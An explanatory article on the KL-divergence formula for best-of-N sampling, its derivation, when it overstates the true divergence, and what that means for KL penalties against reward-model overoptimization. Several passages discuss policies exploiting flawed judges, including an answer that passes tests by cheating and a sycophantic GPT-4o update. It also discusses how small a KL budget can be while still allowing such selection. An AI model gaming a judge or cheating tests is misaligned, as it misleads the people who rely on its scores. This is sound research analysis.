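# The KL formula for best-of-N sampling and how little divergence strong selection needs

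## What are best-of-N sampling and KL divergence, and why are they discussed together?

Best-of-N sampling gets better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, an automatic judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced in 1951, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. AI researchers use it to track how far a model has moved from its starting point, and many limit it to guard against the model learning to produce answers that a faulty judge overrates. Best-of-N is relevant to this precaution because it selects answers very strictly yet has a small KL divergence.

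### Drawing N answers and keeping one

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call this assignment a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The reference policy is the model before any selection or further training.

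Best-of-N sampling draws N answers independently from the reference policy, which it leaves unchanged, and gives the user the one that a judge scores highest. Because the draws are independent, the same answer can come up more than once. The judge is usually a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, but it can also be an automatic metric or a grading program. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It takes more computation for every answer, as Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao point out in OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Developers also use it to make training data. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on best-of-N answers, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

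For example, suppose the model is asked when the Titanic sank and has only four possible answers, which is a big simplification. The ship hit the iceberg at 11:40 p.m. on 14 April 1912 and sank in the early hours of the 15th. Suppose also that the judge gives higher scores to more detailed answers and cannot check them.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Judge's score | True quality | Probability under best-of-4 |
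|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 40% | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| "April 1912" | 30% | 2 | 2 | 21% |
| "15 April 1912" | 20% | 3 | 3 | 42% |
| "14 April 1912, at 11:40 p.m." | 10% | 4 | 0 | 34% |

The last column can be calculated from the chance of drawing each answer. Best-of-N selects the wrong answer at the bottom whenever it appears at least once in four draws, which happens 34% of the time. It selects "1912" only if all four draws produce it, which happens about 3% of the time. The model hasn't changed, but the procedure gives answers with new probabilities, so it counts as a new policy, and we can ask how far that policy lies from the reference.

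The judge's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to track is the true reward. In the example, the average proxy reward rises with N, from 2.00 at N = 1 to 3.08 at N = 4 and 3.51 at N = 8. The average true reward rises from 1.60 at N = 1 to 1.78 at N = 2, then falls to 1.70 at N = 4 and 1.23 at N = 8. When N is large enough, the user almost always gets the wrong answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this effect overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Past some point, pushing the proxy reward higher lowers the true reward. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, stresses that an overoptimized model really does improve at what the judge measures, even on fresh prompts, and that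 the fault lies in the measure. His main example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, after offline tests had looked good, and withdrew three days later because the model had begun to endorse nearly anything users told it. Part of the training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that part had outweighed the rest.

### KL divergence as evidence per answer

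Suppose somebody hands you an answer and asks which policy wrote it, the reference or the new one. If the new policy gives that answer three times as often as the reference does, then seeing it should shift your odds by a factor of three towards the new policy. This factor is the answer's probability ratio. Taking its logarithm turns the evidence into something you can add up over several answers. KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, over answers that the new policy did in fact write:

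KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) × log [ new(y) / reference(y) ]

The sum is over all possible answers y, and new(y) and reference(y) are the probabilities the two policies give to y. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

In the Titanic example, the wrong answer has a probability ratio of 3.4, so seeing it gives 1.24 nats of evidence for best-of-4. "1912" is strong evidence against best-of-4, at −2.75 nats, but best-of-4 rarely gives that answer, so it adds little to the average. The average over all four answers is 0.59 nats. One answer therefore multiplies the odds that best-of-4 produced it by about 1.8 on average, which still leaves considerable doubt. Five separate answers to the same question would typically bring even odds to about 19 to 1.

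KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit in general. It is also lopsided, which a coin shows well. Let the reference be a fair coin and the new policy a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then

KL(biased ‖ fair) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(fair ‖ biased) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

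The second figure is larger because a fair coin often lands tails, and each tail is strong evidence against a coin that rarely does. If the biased coin always landed heads, the divergence from new to reference would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence from reference to new would be infinite, because a single tail rules out a coin that always lands heads.

Work on language models normally uses the first direction, from new to reference. This direction heavily penalizes a policy for writing things that the reference would almost never write, but penalizes it very little for leaving out things that the reference would often say. A model that dropped answers making up half of the reference's probability, and kept the rest in their old proportions, would have a divergence of 0.69 nats, the same as the coin that always lands heads.

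### The KL penalty

In this field, KL divergence comes up most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains how this last step can go wrong. A reward model can be accurate on average over the answers that people compared and still be badly wrong about some others. Training reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores. The language model also changes as it trains, so it may start producing answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, where nobody has checked the reward model.

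The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new ‖ reference)

This deduction is called the KL penalty, and β sets its size. With β = 0.1, a change that adds one nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracts β times the log of the probability ratio from the score of every answer, which on average comes to β times the KL divergence. Training code commonly spreads the penalty over the tokens of an answer and adds the reward model's score once, at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

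Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference. For some runs, they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. One of their targets was 8 nats.

A researcher can also limit the KL divergence directly to at most K, called the KL budget, and ask for the highest expected proxy reward that any policy can reach within that limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) state the problem this way in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and call a preset KL budget the "consensus recipe" against overoptimization.

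The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues write out. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the Titanic example with β = 1, this policy has an average proxy reward of 3.08, the same as best-of-4, at a KL divergence of 0.54 nats, slightly less than that of best-of-4. Selection and penalized training can therefore earn similar proxy rewards, but here they differ more in true reward. The penalized policy gives the wrong answer 43% of the time, against 34% for best-of-4, and its average true reward is 1.37, which is worse than using the reference unchanged. The example is contrived to include a mistake that the reference already makes one time in ten, but it shows that a policy with a smaller divergence can do more harm.

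### The hope, and the difficulty with it

Researchers give several reasons for keeping a policy close to the reference model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy from writing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen in training, since its scores mean less on unfamiliar summaries. They also wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept most of its original abilities. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, people judged only the style of a text, so the KL term had to keep it coherent and on topic.

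*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on the theory of KL penalties, describes the more general hope behind this, that balancing reward against closeness to the reference will give good results even though the reward is partly wrong. Keeping the policy close to the reference should limit how much it can exploit the judge.

Many developers act on this hope. According to the online RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL term is the most popular way to restrain the optimizer and appears in most implementations of training from human feedback as of 2026. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs for reasoning that dropped the penalty and worked well, at least one of which used rule-based rewards instead of a learned judge. The same paper calls KL control a "last-resort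 hedge" because it limits how far a bad proxy can lead the policy but doesn't improve the proxy. That seems fair, but a hedge can still be worth having as long as the limit is tight.

Best-of-N sampling casts doubt on how tight a KL limit is. Hilton and Gao measure the amount of optimization by KL divergence. Best-of-N does little by that measure, because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, and they conclude that the method suits only small amounts of optimization. But when N = 1000, the user sees the answer the judge scores highest out of a thousand. Most people would call that drastic selection, yet its KL divergence is only 5.9 nats by the usual formula, which is below the 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for one of their runs.

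If the judge's worst errors are among answers that the reference writes once in a thousand tries, a policy could learn to produce them often while staying within a KL budget of that size. Gao and colleagues warned more generally that very small but well-aimed changes to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour within a small KL budget. They advised against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

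A milder interpretation is that six nats may be too small a divergence for anything very alarming to happen. Best-of-N only returns answers that the reference policy wrote, so it cannot find an exploit that the reference would never have produced. Best-of-N is a good way to test which interpretation is right, because its KL divergence can be calculated, at least approximately, from N alone.

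## Where does the formula come from, and what does it give for one answer in a thousand?

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is

KL(best-of-N ‖ reference) = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 1000, the formula gives 5.91 nats. The derivation is short, but it assumes that the judge never gives two different answers the same score, and that every answer is so improbable that N draws almost never include the same one twice. The Titanic example badly violates the second assumption because one of its four answers has a probability of 40%. The formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4 in that example, while the true figure is 0.59. The assumption is usually more reasonable for long answers from a language model, because the same point can be worded in many ways.

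### The derivation

The derivation ignores an answer's text and uses only its rank, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. An answer with rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's answers.

Take a single answer from the reference policy. Its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition, since 30% of answers lie in the bottom 30%, and the same goes for any other cut-off. Statisticians would say that the rank u is uniform, with a density of 1 everywhere. (The density at a point is the chance of landing in a narrow interval around it, divided by the width of the interval.)

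Now draw N answers and keep the best. Its rank is below u only if all N ranks are below u. The draws are independent, so the chance of this is u × u × … × u, or u^N. The density is the rate at which this chance grows as u increases:

density of the winner's rank = N × u^(N−1)

For N = 2 the density is 2u, so an answer at the top is twice as likely as before, and an answer in the middle is just as likely. For N = 1000 the density is 0.04 at rank 0.99 and rises to 1000 at rank 1.

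Because the reference density is 1, N × u^(N−1) is also the probability ratio of an answer with rank u. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-N policy in this form, as the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, over the answers that best-of-N returns. The logarithm is

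log N + (N−1) × log u

Here log N is a constant, so we only need the average of log u. That average is the integral of N × u^(N−1) × log u from 0 to 1, which equals −1/N.

There is also a way to see this without calculus. If u is uniform, then −log u behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that never ages, so that its chance of failing in the next minute is always the same, and that lasts one unit of time on average. The highest of N ranks has the smallest −log u, so it corresponds to the first failure among N such bulbs. N bulbs produce failures N times as fast as one bulb does, so the first failure comes after 1/N units on average. The average of log u is therefore −1/N, and

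KL = log N + (N−1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N

Mroueh (2024) proves the result similarly in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, by comparing the longest of N such lifetimes with a single one.

The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to best-of-N, is N − 1 − log N in Mroueh's list. For N = 1000 it is 992 nats, which is so large because best-of-1000 almost never returns an ordinary answer.

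### Where did the judge go?

The formula contains neither the judge's scores nor the true reward. The derivation uses only ranks, which are uniform under the reference policy whichever judge assigns them. Stiennon and colleagues point out that best-of-N gives the same result if the scores change in any way that preserves their order. The KL divergence would stay the same even if a different judge put the answers in a completely different order and best-of-N returned different answers.

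At N = 1000, the divergence is 5.91 nats whether the judge is accurate, is fooled by confident detail or prefers the worst answers. It is the same for a judge that scores each answer by a checksum of its text, even though the answers that judge picks are no better on average than random ones. The judge has to be consistent, because if it gave every answer a fresh random score, the selection would be random and the divergence would be zero.

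Gui and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, the divergence is also the same for every prompt, so averaging it over a set of prompts doesn't change it.

Statisticians have a similar result for ranked-set sampling, in which they roughly rank the items in small groups and then carefully measure one item from each group. *On uncertainty and information properties of ranked set samples* (2013) calls the KL divergence between such a sample and an ordinary random sample "distribution free", meaning that it depends on the size of the groups and how often the ranking is wrong, but not on how the measured quantity is distributed. Ranking errors make this divergence smaller because it compares the measured values. For a language model, random errors by the judge would likewise shrink a divergence that compared the true rewards of the answers. But the KL divergence in the usual formula compares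 the answers themselves, and it's just as large when the judge is wrong.

This matters when using KL divergence as a safeguard, because the best-of-N figure measures how strictly the judge selected, not whether the selection helped.

### The values, and what a doubling adds

The table gives the KL divergence for several values of N, with log N for comparison. A strict cut is a policy that samples only from the reference policy's top-scoring answers, in their original proportions. The last column gives the share of answers that a strict cut with the same divergence would keep.

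| N | log N (nats) | log N − (N−1)/N (nats) | Strict cut with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | top 82% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.20 | top 30% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | top 4.2% |
| 1000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 | top 0.0045% |

Doubling the number of answers from N to 2N doubles the computation and adds log 2 − 1/(2N) nats of divergence. Going from one answer to two adds 0.19 nats, from two to four adds 0.44, and from four to eight adds 0.57. Later doublings add closer to log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but always less. Going from 1000 answers to 60,000 takes sixty times the computation and adds only 4.1 nats.

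### Why the figure is 5.91 and not 6.91

Treating the best of 1000 answers as a one-in-a-thousand answer gives a rough estimate of the KL divergence, log 1000 = 6.91 nats. In OpenAI's 2022 post, Hilton and Gao mention log N as the naive guess and call it roughly correct.

The exact KL divergence is log 1000, or about 6.91 nats, for a slightly different procedure. Suppose somebody knew the score that marks the top thousandth of the reference policy's answers and kept drawing until an answer reached it. Every answer in the top thousandth would become 1000 times as probable, and every other answer would have probability zero. The logarithm of the probability ratio would be log 1000 for every answer returned, so its average, the KL divergence, would be log 1000. This procedure also needs 1000 draws on average, though the number varies.

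Best-of-1000 always stops after 1000 draws and keeps the best one. The chance that no draw lands in the top thousandth is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the winner comes from the top thousandth only 63% of the time. It comes from the next thousandth 23% of the time, from the one after that 9% of the time, and from further down the remaining 5%.

The probability ratio is 1000 only for the highest-ranked answer. It drops to 368 at the lower edge of the top thousandth and to 135 one thousandth further down. On average, its logarithm is 0.999 nats below log 1000. About three quarters of that gap comes from winners outside the top thousandth, and the rest comes from winners inside it but below the very top.

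The two figures aren't interchangeable, but the correction doesn't make the KL limit a better safeguard, because it makes the divergence of best-of-1000 even smaller.

### From a footnote to the axis of a graph

The formula entered the literature on human feedback in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues gave it without a derivation in a footnote to an appendix. They had been testing automatic measures of summary quality by selecting the best of up to 2048 summaries, and they wanted to compare how far best-of-N and reinforcement learning move from the original model. In their list of policies, they put best-of-8 at 1.2 nats, best-of-64 at 3.2 and best-of-512 at 5.2.

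Stiennon and colleagues drew the summaries at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its likelier tokens even more often than its own probabilities imply. The formula gives the divergence from the distribution they sampled, which is the model at that temperature. The figures above therefore don't include any difference between that distribution and the model at its ordinary temperature of 1.

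Hilton and Gao's 2022 post for OpenAI presented the formula to a wider audience, with the condition that no single answer has a positive probability. It also explained how to estimate the average true reward of best-of-N without rerunning the procedure for each N. A researcher draws one large batch of answers, sorts them by the judge's score, and calculates how often each answer would win if N of them were picked at random. In a batch of four with N = 2, the top answer wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one, so their true rewards get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

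These two results make it easy to plot true reward against KL divergence. Researchers get each point's height from the batch and calculate its horizontal position with the formula, so they don't have to measure the divergence. For a trained policy, they have to estimate the divergence from a limited number of answers, which Gui and colleagues describe as potentially very difficult because there are so many possible texts.

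Gao and colleagues used such graphs to study overoptimization. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-N with the formula, citing the appendix by Stiennon and colleagues, and plotted the judge's score and the true reward against it. Their first experiments went up to N = 1000, or about 6 nats. They then extended one to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, to test whether their fitted curve would hold at stronger selection.

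Other researchers also treated the formula as an equality. Mroueh lists five papers from 2020 to 2024 that did so, and Beirami and colleagues include a 2023 paper by Scheurer and others in a similar list. The equality holds under the derivation's assumptions, but a real language model gives a nonzero probability to every answer it can write, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is then only an upper bound.

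More recent papers adopt the correction and treat the formula as an upper bound. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew 256 answers to each of 1000 prompts to study how policies exploit reward models. They state that the KL divergence of best-of-N is "at most" log N − (N−1)/N, which they put at about 4.5 nats for N = 256. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses the bound, in a proof that compares best-of-N with the policy that maximizes reward under a KL limit.

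## When is the formula exact, and how far below it can the true divergence lie?

The formula is exact when no two answers tie and no single answer has a positive probability. For a real language model it is only an upper bound, which Beirami and colleagues proved in 2024. The true KL divergence is often so close to the bound that the difference doesn't matter, but it can also be far lower. In some cases it is less than one nat even with a thousand draws.

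### The exact probabilities

Best-of-N returns a particular answer y when at least one of the N draws produces it and none produces anything with a higher score. If no two answers have the same score, the chance of this is

best-of-N(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

Here F(y) is the rank of y, and G(y) is the share of the reference policy's answers that score strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all N draws score no higher than y. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which they all score lower, so y is never drawn. In the Titanic example, "15 April 1912" has F = 0.9 and G = 0.7. With N = 4 its probability is 0.9^4 − 0.7^4 = 0.656 − 0.240 = 0.416, which is the 42% in the table.

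The difference between F and G is the answer's probability under the reference policy. When this is tiny, the probability ratio is nearly N × F^(N−1), as in the derivation without ties. But a common answer covers a wide range of ranks, and its probability ratio is the average of N × u^(N−1) over that range. This averaging lowers the KL divergence.

### Why the formula can only be too high

We can represent the answers as segments of the line from 0 to 1, ordered from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right. Each segment's length equals its answer's probability under the reference policy. Sampling from that policy then means picking a point uniformly at random and returning the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N such points independently and returns the answer whose segment contains the rightmost one.

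The formula gives the KL divergence between the distribution of the rightmost of N random points and that of a single random point. The user sees only the answer, which the point determines, so the answer can't reveal more than the point does about which policy produced it. This is an instance of the data processing inequality: processing an observation can't raise the KL divergence between two distributions it might have come from. The divergence between the answers therefore can't exceed the divergence between the points.

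The shortfall is the evidence in the winning point's position within its segment. Beirami and colleagues calculate it answer by answer. If a segment is very short, the winning point is about equally likely to fall anywhere in it, so hiding its position loses almost nothing. If the top answer's segment covers half the ruler, the rightmost of 1000 points nearly always lies very near the segment's right end, but that evidence is lost because the user gets the same answer from any point in the segment.

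The theorem holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds for the average over any set of prompts. Unlike the formula, the true value can vary a lot from prompt to prompt. If half the prompts in a test set had a divergence of 0.1 nats and the other half 5.9, the average would be 3.0, but the formula would give 5.9.

Beirami and colleagues assume that no two answers have the same score. Mroueh considers this unrealistic and proves the bound without it, for both finite and infinite sets of answers. The proof applies the data processing inequality twice, first from ranks to scores and then from scores to answers. The second step works if best-of-N keeps tied answers in their reference proportions, as it does when it breaks ties at random. The same argument gives bounds for several other measures of the distance between two policies.

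### A coin and a pass/fail judge

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that has just two answers, each with a probability of one half. Call them heads and tails, and suppose that the judge prefers heads. Best-of-N returns tails only if all N draws are tails, which has a probability of 1/2^N. The KL divergence is

KL = log 2 − h(1/2^N)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands tails with probability p. As N grows, h shrinks to zero and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. It can't go any higher because best-of-N can at most double the probability of heads. Ten draws already return heads 99.9% of the time, and another 990 draws can improve only the remaining 0.1%. The formula nevertheless rises from 1.40 nats at N = 10 to 5.91 at N = 1000.

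Ties can also open a large gap, even if the model never writes the same answer twice. Suppose the judge is a grader that only passes or fails an answer, as a program that runs tests on code might do, and that one reference answer in a thousand passes. With N = 1000, at least one answer passes 63.2% of the time. Passing answers become 632 times as probable as before, and failing answers 0.368 times as probable, so

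KL = 0.632 × log 632 + 0.368 × log 0.368 ≈ 3.71 nats

This is 2.20 nats below the formula. Nearly all of the difference, 2.17 nats, comes from the 37% of cases in which nothing passes. The formula assumes the judge then ranks the failures and returns the best one. A pass/fail judge gives them all the same score, so the user gets an ordinary failure.

| N | Formula (nats) | Fair coin (nats) | Pass/fail judge, 1 in 1000 passes (nats) |
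|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 3.71 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

The last column levels off at log 1000, or 6.91 nats, because passing answers can become at most 1000 times as probable.

Drawing until an answer passes, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, has exactly that divergence. They found a way to estimate it without knowing the pass rate, though best-of-N has no estimator this simple. If the first pass comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1), and its expected value is exactly the KL divergence.

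### How much repetition it takes

When no two answers have the same score, Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most

2 × N × (N−1) × c

where c is the chance that two independent answers from the reference policy are identical. A batch of N answers contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so this limit is four times the number of identical pairs one would expect in the batch. Because c is never larger than the probability of the most common answer, the gap must be small if N² times that probability is far below 1. At N = 1000, to guarantee a gap of no more than 0.1 nats, c would have to be about one in 20 million or less.

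That guarantee is usually much stricter than it needs to be. Beirami and colleagues calculated the true divergence for models with 10, 100, 1000 and 10,000 equally likely answers, and found that the formula stays close until N approaches the number of answers. At N = 1000, the formula is correct to two decimal places for 10,000 possible answers. For 1000 possible answers, the true divergence is 5.87 nats, only 0.04 below the formula. A typical batch in that case contains about 500 identical pairs, and the theorem would allow a gap of nearly 2000 nats. The true divergence falls to 4.60 nats for 100 possible answers and 2.30 for 10. A few repeats therefore do little harm, but the formula is badly wrong when the judge's top-ranked answers are so common that best-of-N would find them with far fewer than N draws.

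The formula can exceed the true divergence by any amount. Let ε be the reference probability of the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-N can multiply that probability by at most 1/ε, since it can't exceed 1, and it raises no other answer's probability by a larger factor. The true divergence therefore can't exceed log(1/ε), while the formula keeps growing with log N. Once N is much larger than 1/ε, doubling N adds almost nothing to the true divergence.

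Before that point, the divergence can rise in steps. In one of their constructed examples, a model has five answers. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At N = 100, the true divergence is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62, because best-of-N almost always returns the second-best answer. At N = 10,000, it returns the best answer 63% of the time, and the true divergence rises to 5.67 nats, while the formula gives 8.21. If the rare answer exploited a flaw in the judge, the divergence would stay low until N was large enough for best-of-N to find it.

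### Gemma and the capital of France

Beirami and colleagues also tested the formula on a real model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Four prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, asked the model to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, name the capital of France, and give three tips for staying healthy. The judge's score was the log-probability that Gemma itself gave to the answer. In a second round, shorter answers received higher scores.

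For two of the prompts, including the one about France, Gemma's answers varied little, and the formula clearly overestimated the divergence even at N ≈ 20. For example, if a model gave one wording 90% of the time and the judge scored that wording highest, the divergence could never exceed log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, while the formula gives 2.05 nats at N = 20.

We can't tell from this how often the formula fails in practice, because the researchers picked the prompts by hand. The first judge also preferred the answers that Gemma was most likely to repeat, which makes the gap as large as possible. But the results were similar with the judge that preferred short answers, so the first judge's preference can't fully explain the gap.

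Nobody can list every answer that a real model might write, so the exact probabilities are out of reach. However, it's easy to calculate the reference probability of the one answer that best-of-N returned. Beirami and colleagues built an estimator from that number, which they also call ε:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^N × [log N + (N−1) × log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N] × log([1 − (1−ε)^N] / ε)

The second half treats the returned answer as a single segment at the top of the ruler. The first half treats everything below it as infinitely many tiny segments, as the original derivation does. A researcher averages the results of several best-of-N runs. The estimate always lies between zero and the formula and approaches the formula when ε is tiny.

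If the returned answer were the highest-scoring one the model could write, d(ε) would be a proven upper bound. The returned answer often isn't the highest-scoring one, and the researchers could only conjecture that the average estimate is never below the true divergence. Tests on tens of thousands of randomly generated cases supported the conjecture, but the researchers gave no proof. The original formula can be used to certify that a policy stays within a KL budget because it is a proven upper bound, but the estimate can't, since it might be too low.

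The estimate can vary greatly from run to run if a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some batches. It also doesn't correct for ties. For the pass/fail judge above, if the model's answers were long and varied, ε would be tiny and the estimate would be close to 5.91 nats instead of 3.71. In that case it's better to measure the pass rate and calculate the divergence directly.

### Selection that isn't all or nothing

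*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a gentler procedure that draws N answers as before but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/β). If β = 1, an answer that scores one point more than another is 2.72 times as likely to be picked. The procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N when β is very small, and stays close to the reference policy when β is very large because the scores then hardly matter. For a fixed β, soft best-of-N approaches the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty as N grows, and its divergence from that policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

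Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved a limit on how far soft best-of-N moves from the reference. For scores between 0 and 1,

KL ≤ log( N / (1 + (N−1) × e^(−1/β)) )

As β approaches zero, this bound becomes log N, so for ordinary best-of-N it's about one nat looser than the usual formula. It also depends only on N, β and the range of the scores, not on which answers have the high scores.

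In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved a limit that does take this into account. Soft best-of-N is never further from the reference than the penalized policy with the same β, however large N is. In the Titanic example with β = 1, the penalized policy has a divergence of 0.54 nats, so soft best-of-N has a divergence of at most 0.54 nats. Aminian and colleagues' limit, adjusted for scores that span three points, is 1.25 nats at N = 4 and approaches 3 nats as N grows.

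Phan and colleagues also give an estimate that needs only the judge's scores. If w₁ to w_N are the probabilities of picking each answer in a batch, the estimate is the sum of wᵢ × log(N × wᵢ). Its average over many batches is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-N, and it exceeds the penalized policy's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggested that the largest possible excess may be nearer 0.15 nats. In their tests, averaging over 16 batches was enough for a reliable upper bound.

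Unlike the estimator for ordinary best-of-N, this estimator accounts for ties, because tied answers share the weight equally. With the 1-in-1000 pass/fail judge, N = 1000 and β close to zero, it averages about 4.15 nats, much closer to the true 3.71 than the formula's 5.91. But if all the answers have different scores, the estimator gives log N, and the formula is the better bound.

Phan and colleagues then tried a model with eight possible answers, keeping the range of scores the same but changing which answers scored high. The divergence was fairly small when the high-scoring answers were already common, and much larger when they were rare.

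### Cheaper selection, and sometimes hardly any

The formula is never too low but can be too high, so selection can use less of a KL budget than people thought. Beirami and colleagues point out that earlier graphs of reward against KL divergence understated how well best-of-N does for its divergence, because the formula placed its points too far to the right. The correction also makes a KL limit look like a weaker safeguard. By the formula, a budget of 4 nats would rule out best-of-1000, but with the pass/fail judge, best-of-1000 has a divergence of 3.71 nats, which is within the budget. If the one answer in a thousand that passes does so by cheating the tests, the user would get a cheating answer 63% of the time.

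The coin example suggests that a large N doesn't always mean strong selection. Taking the best of a thousand flips only doubles the probability of heads, and the result beats an ordinary flip just 75% of the time, counting ties as half. On a question like the capital of France, best-of-1000 may return much the same answer as a single draw. The divergence is small there because the behaviour has hardly changed, so such a case is no evidence that strong selection can stay within a KL limit.

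Best-of-1000 is a fair test of KL limits only if the model's answers vary and the judge scores them differently. Long answers to open-ended questions, scored by a reward model on a fine scale, usually meet both conditions, so 5.9 nats should be about right for them. For short factual questions, or a judge with only a few possible scores, researchers would need to report both N and how often the top answers or scores come up in ordinary sampling.

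## How much does behaviour change at six nats?

Best-of-1000 changes behaviour drastically by almost every measure except the usual KL divergence. The judge scores its answer higher than an ordinary one 99.9% of the time, and anyone who knows that answer's rank can nearly always tell which policy produced it. The KL divergence is only 5.91 nats because it averages logarithms, and the logarithm of 1000 is 6.91. These figures don't identify what changed, because they are the same whether the judge rewards honesty or flattery. Traits unrelated to the score may not change at all.

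The calculations below assume, as the formula does, that answers neither repeat nor tie.

### Rank and win rate

An ordinary answer has an average rank of 0.5. The best of N answers has an average rank of N/(N+1), which is the integral of u × N × u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. For N = 1000 this is 0.999, and half of the winners rank above 0.9993.

The average rank of the answers best-of-N selects is also its win rate against the reference policy, because an answer with rank u beats a fresh reference answer with probability u. Beirami and colleagues explain the result without an integral. If we draw N+1 answers from the reference policy, set one aside at random as the reference answer, and let best-of-N choose from the rest, each of the N+1 answers is equally likely to be the highest. The reference answer therefore wins with probability 1/(N+1), which is 1 in 1001 for N = 1000.

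The win rate rises quickly at first, reaching 89% at N = 8, where the KL divergence is 1.20 nats. Going from 1000 answers to 60,000 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the win rate hardly distinguishes one very strict selection from another. It also counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

### How far the score rises

The size of the win depends on how the judge's scores are spread out. Suppose they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

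average score of the winner = ∫ x × N × Φ(x)^(N−1) × φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of ordinary scores at x, and Φ(x) is the rank of an answer that scores x. Cook (2022) gives a more general version of this integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* and evaluates it numerically. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, found a shortcut that works for N up to 100 million:

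average score of the winner ≈ (0.2069 × log(log N) + 0.942)^4

For N = 1000, this gives an average winning score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that would be about 149. The winners' scores also vary less than ordinary scores, with a standard deviation about 0.35 times as large.

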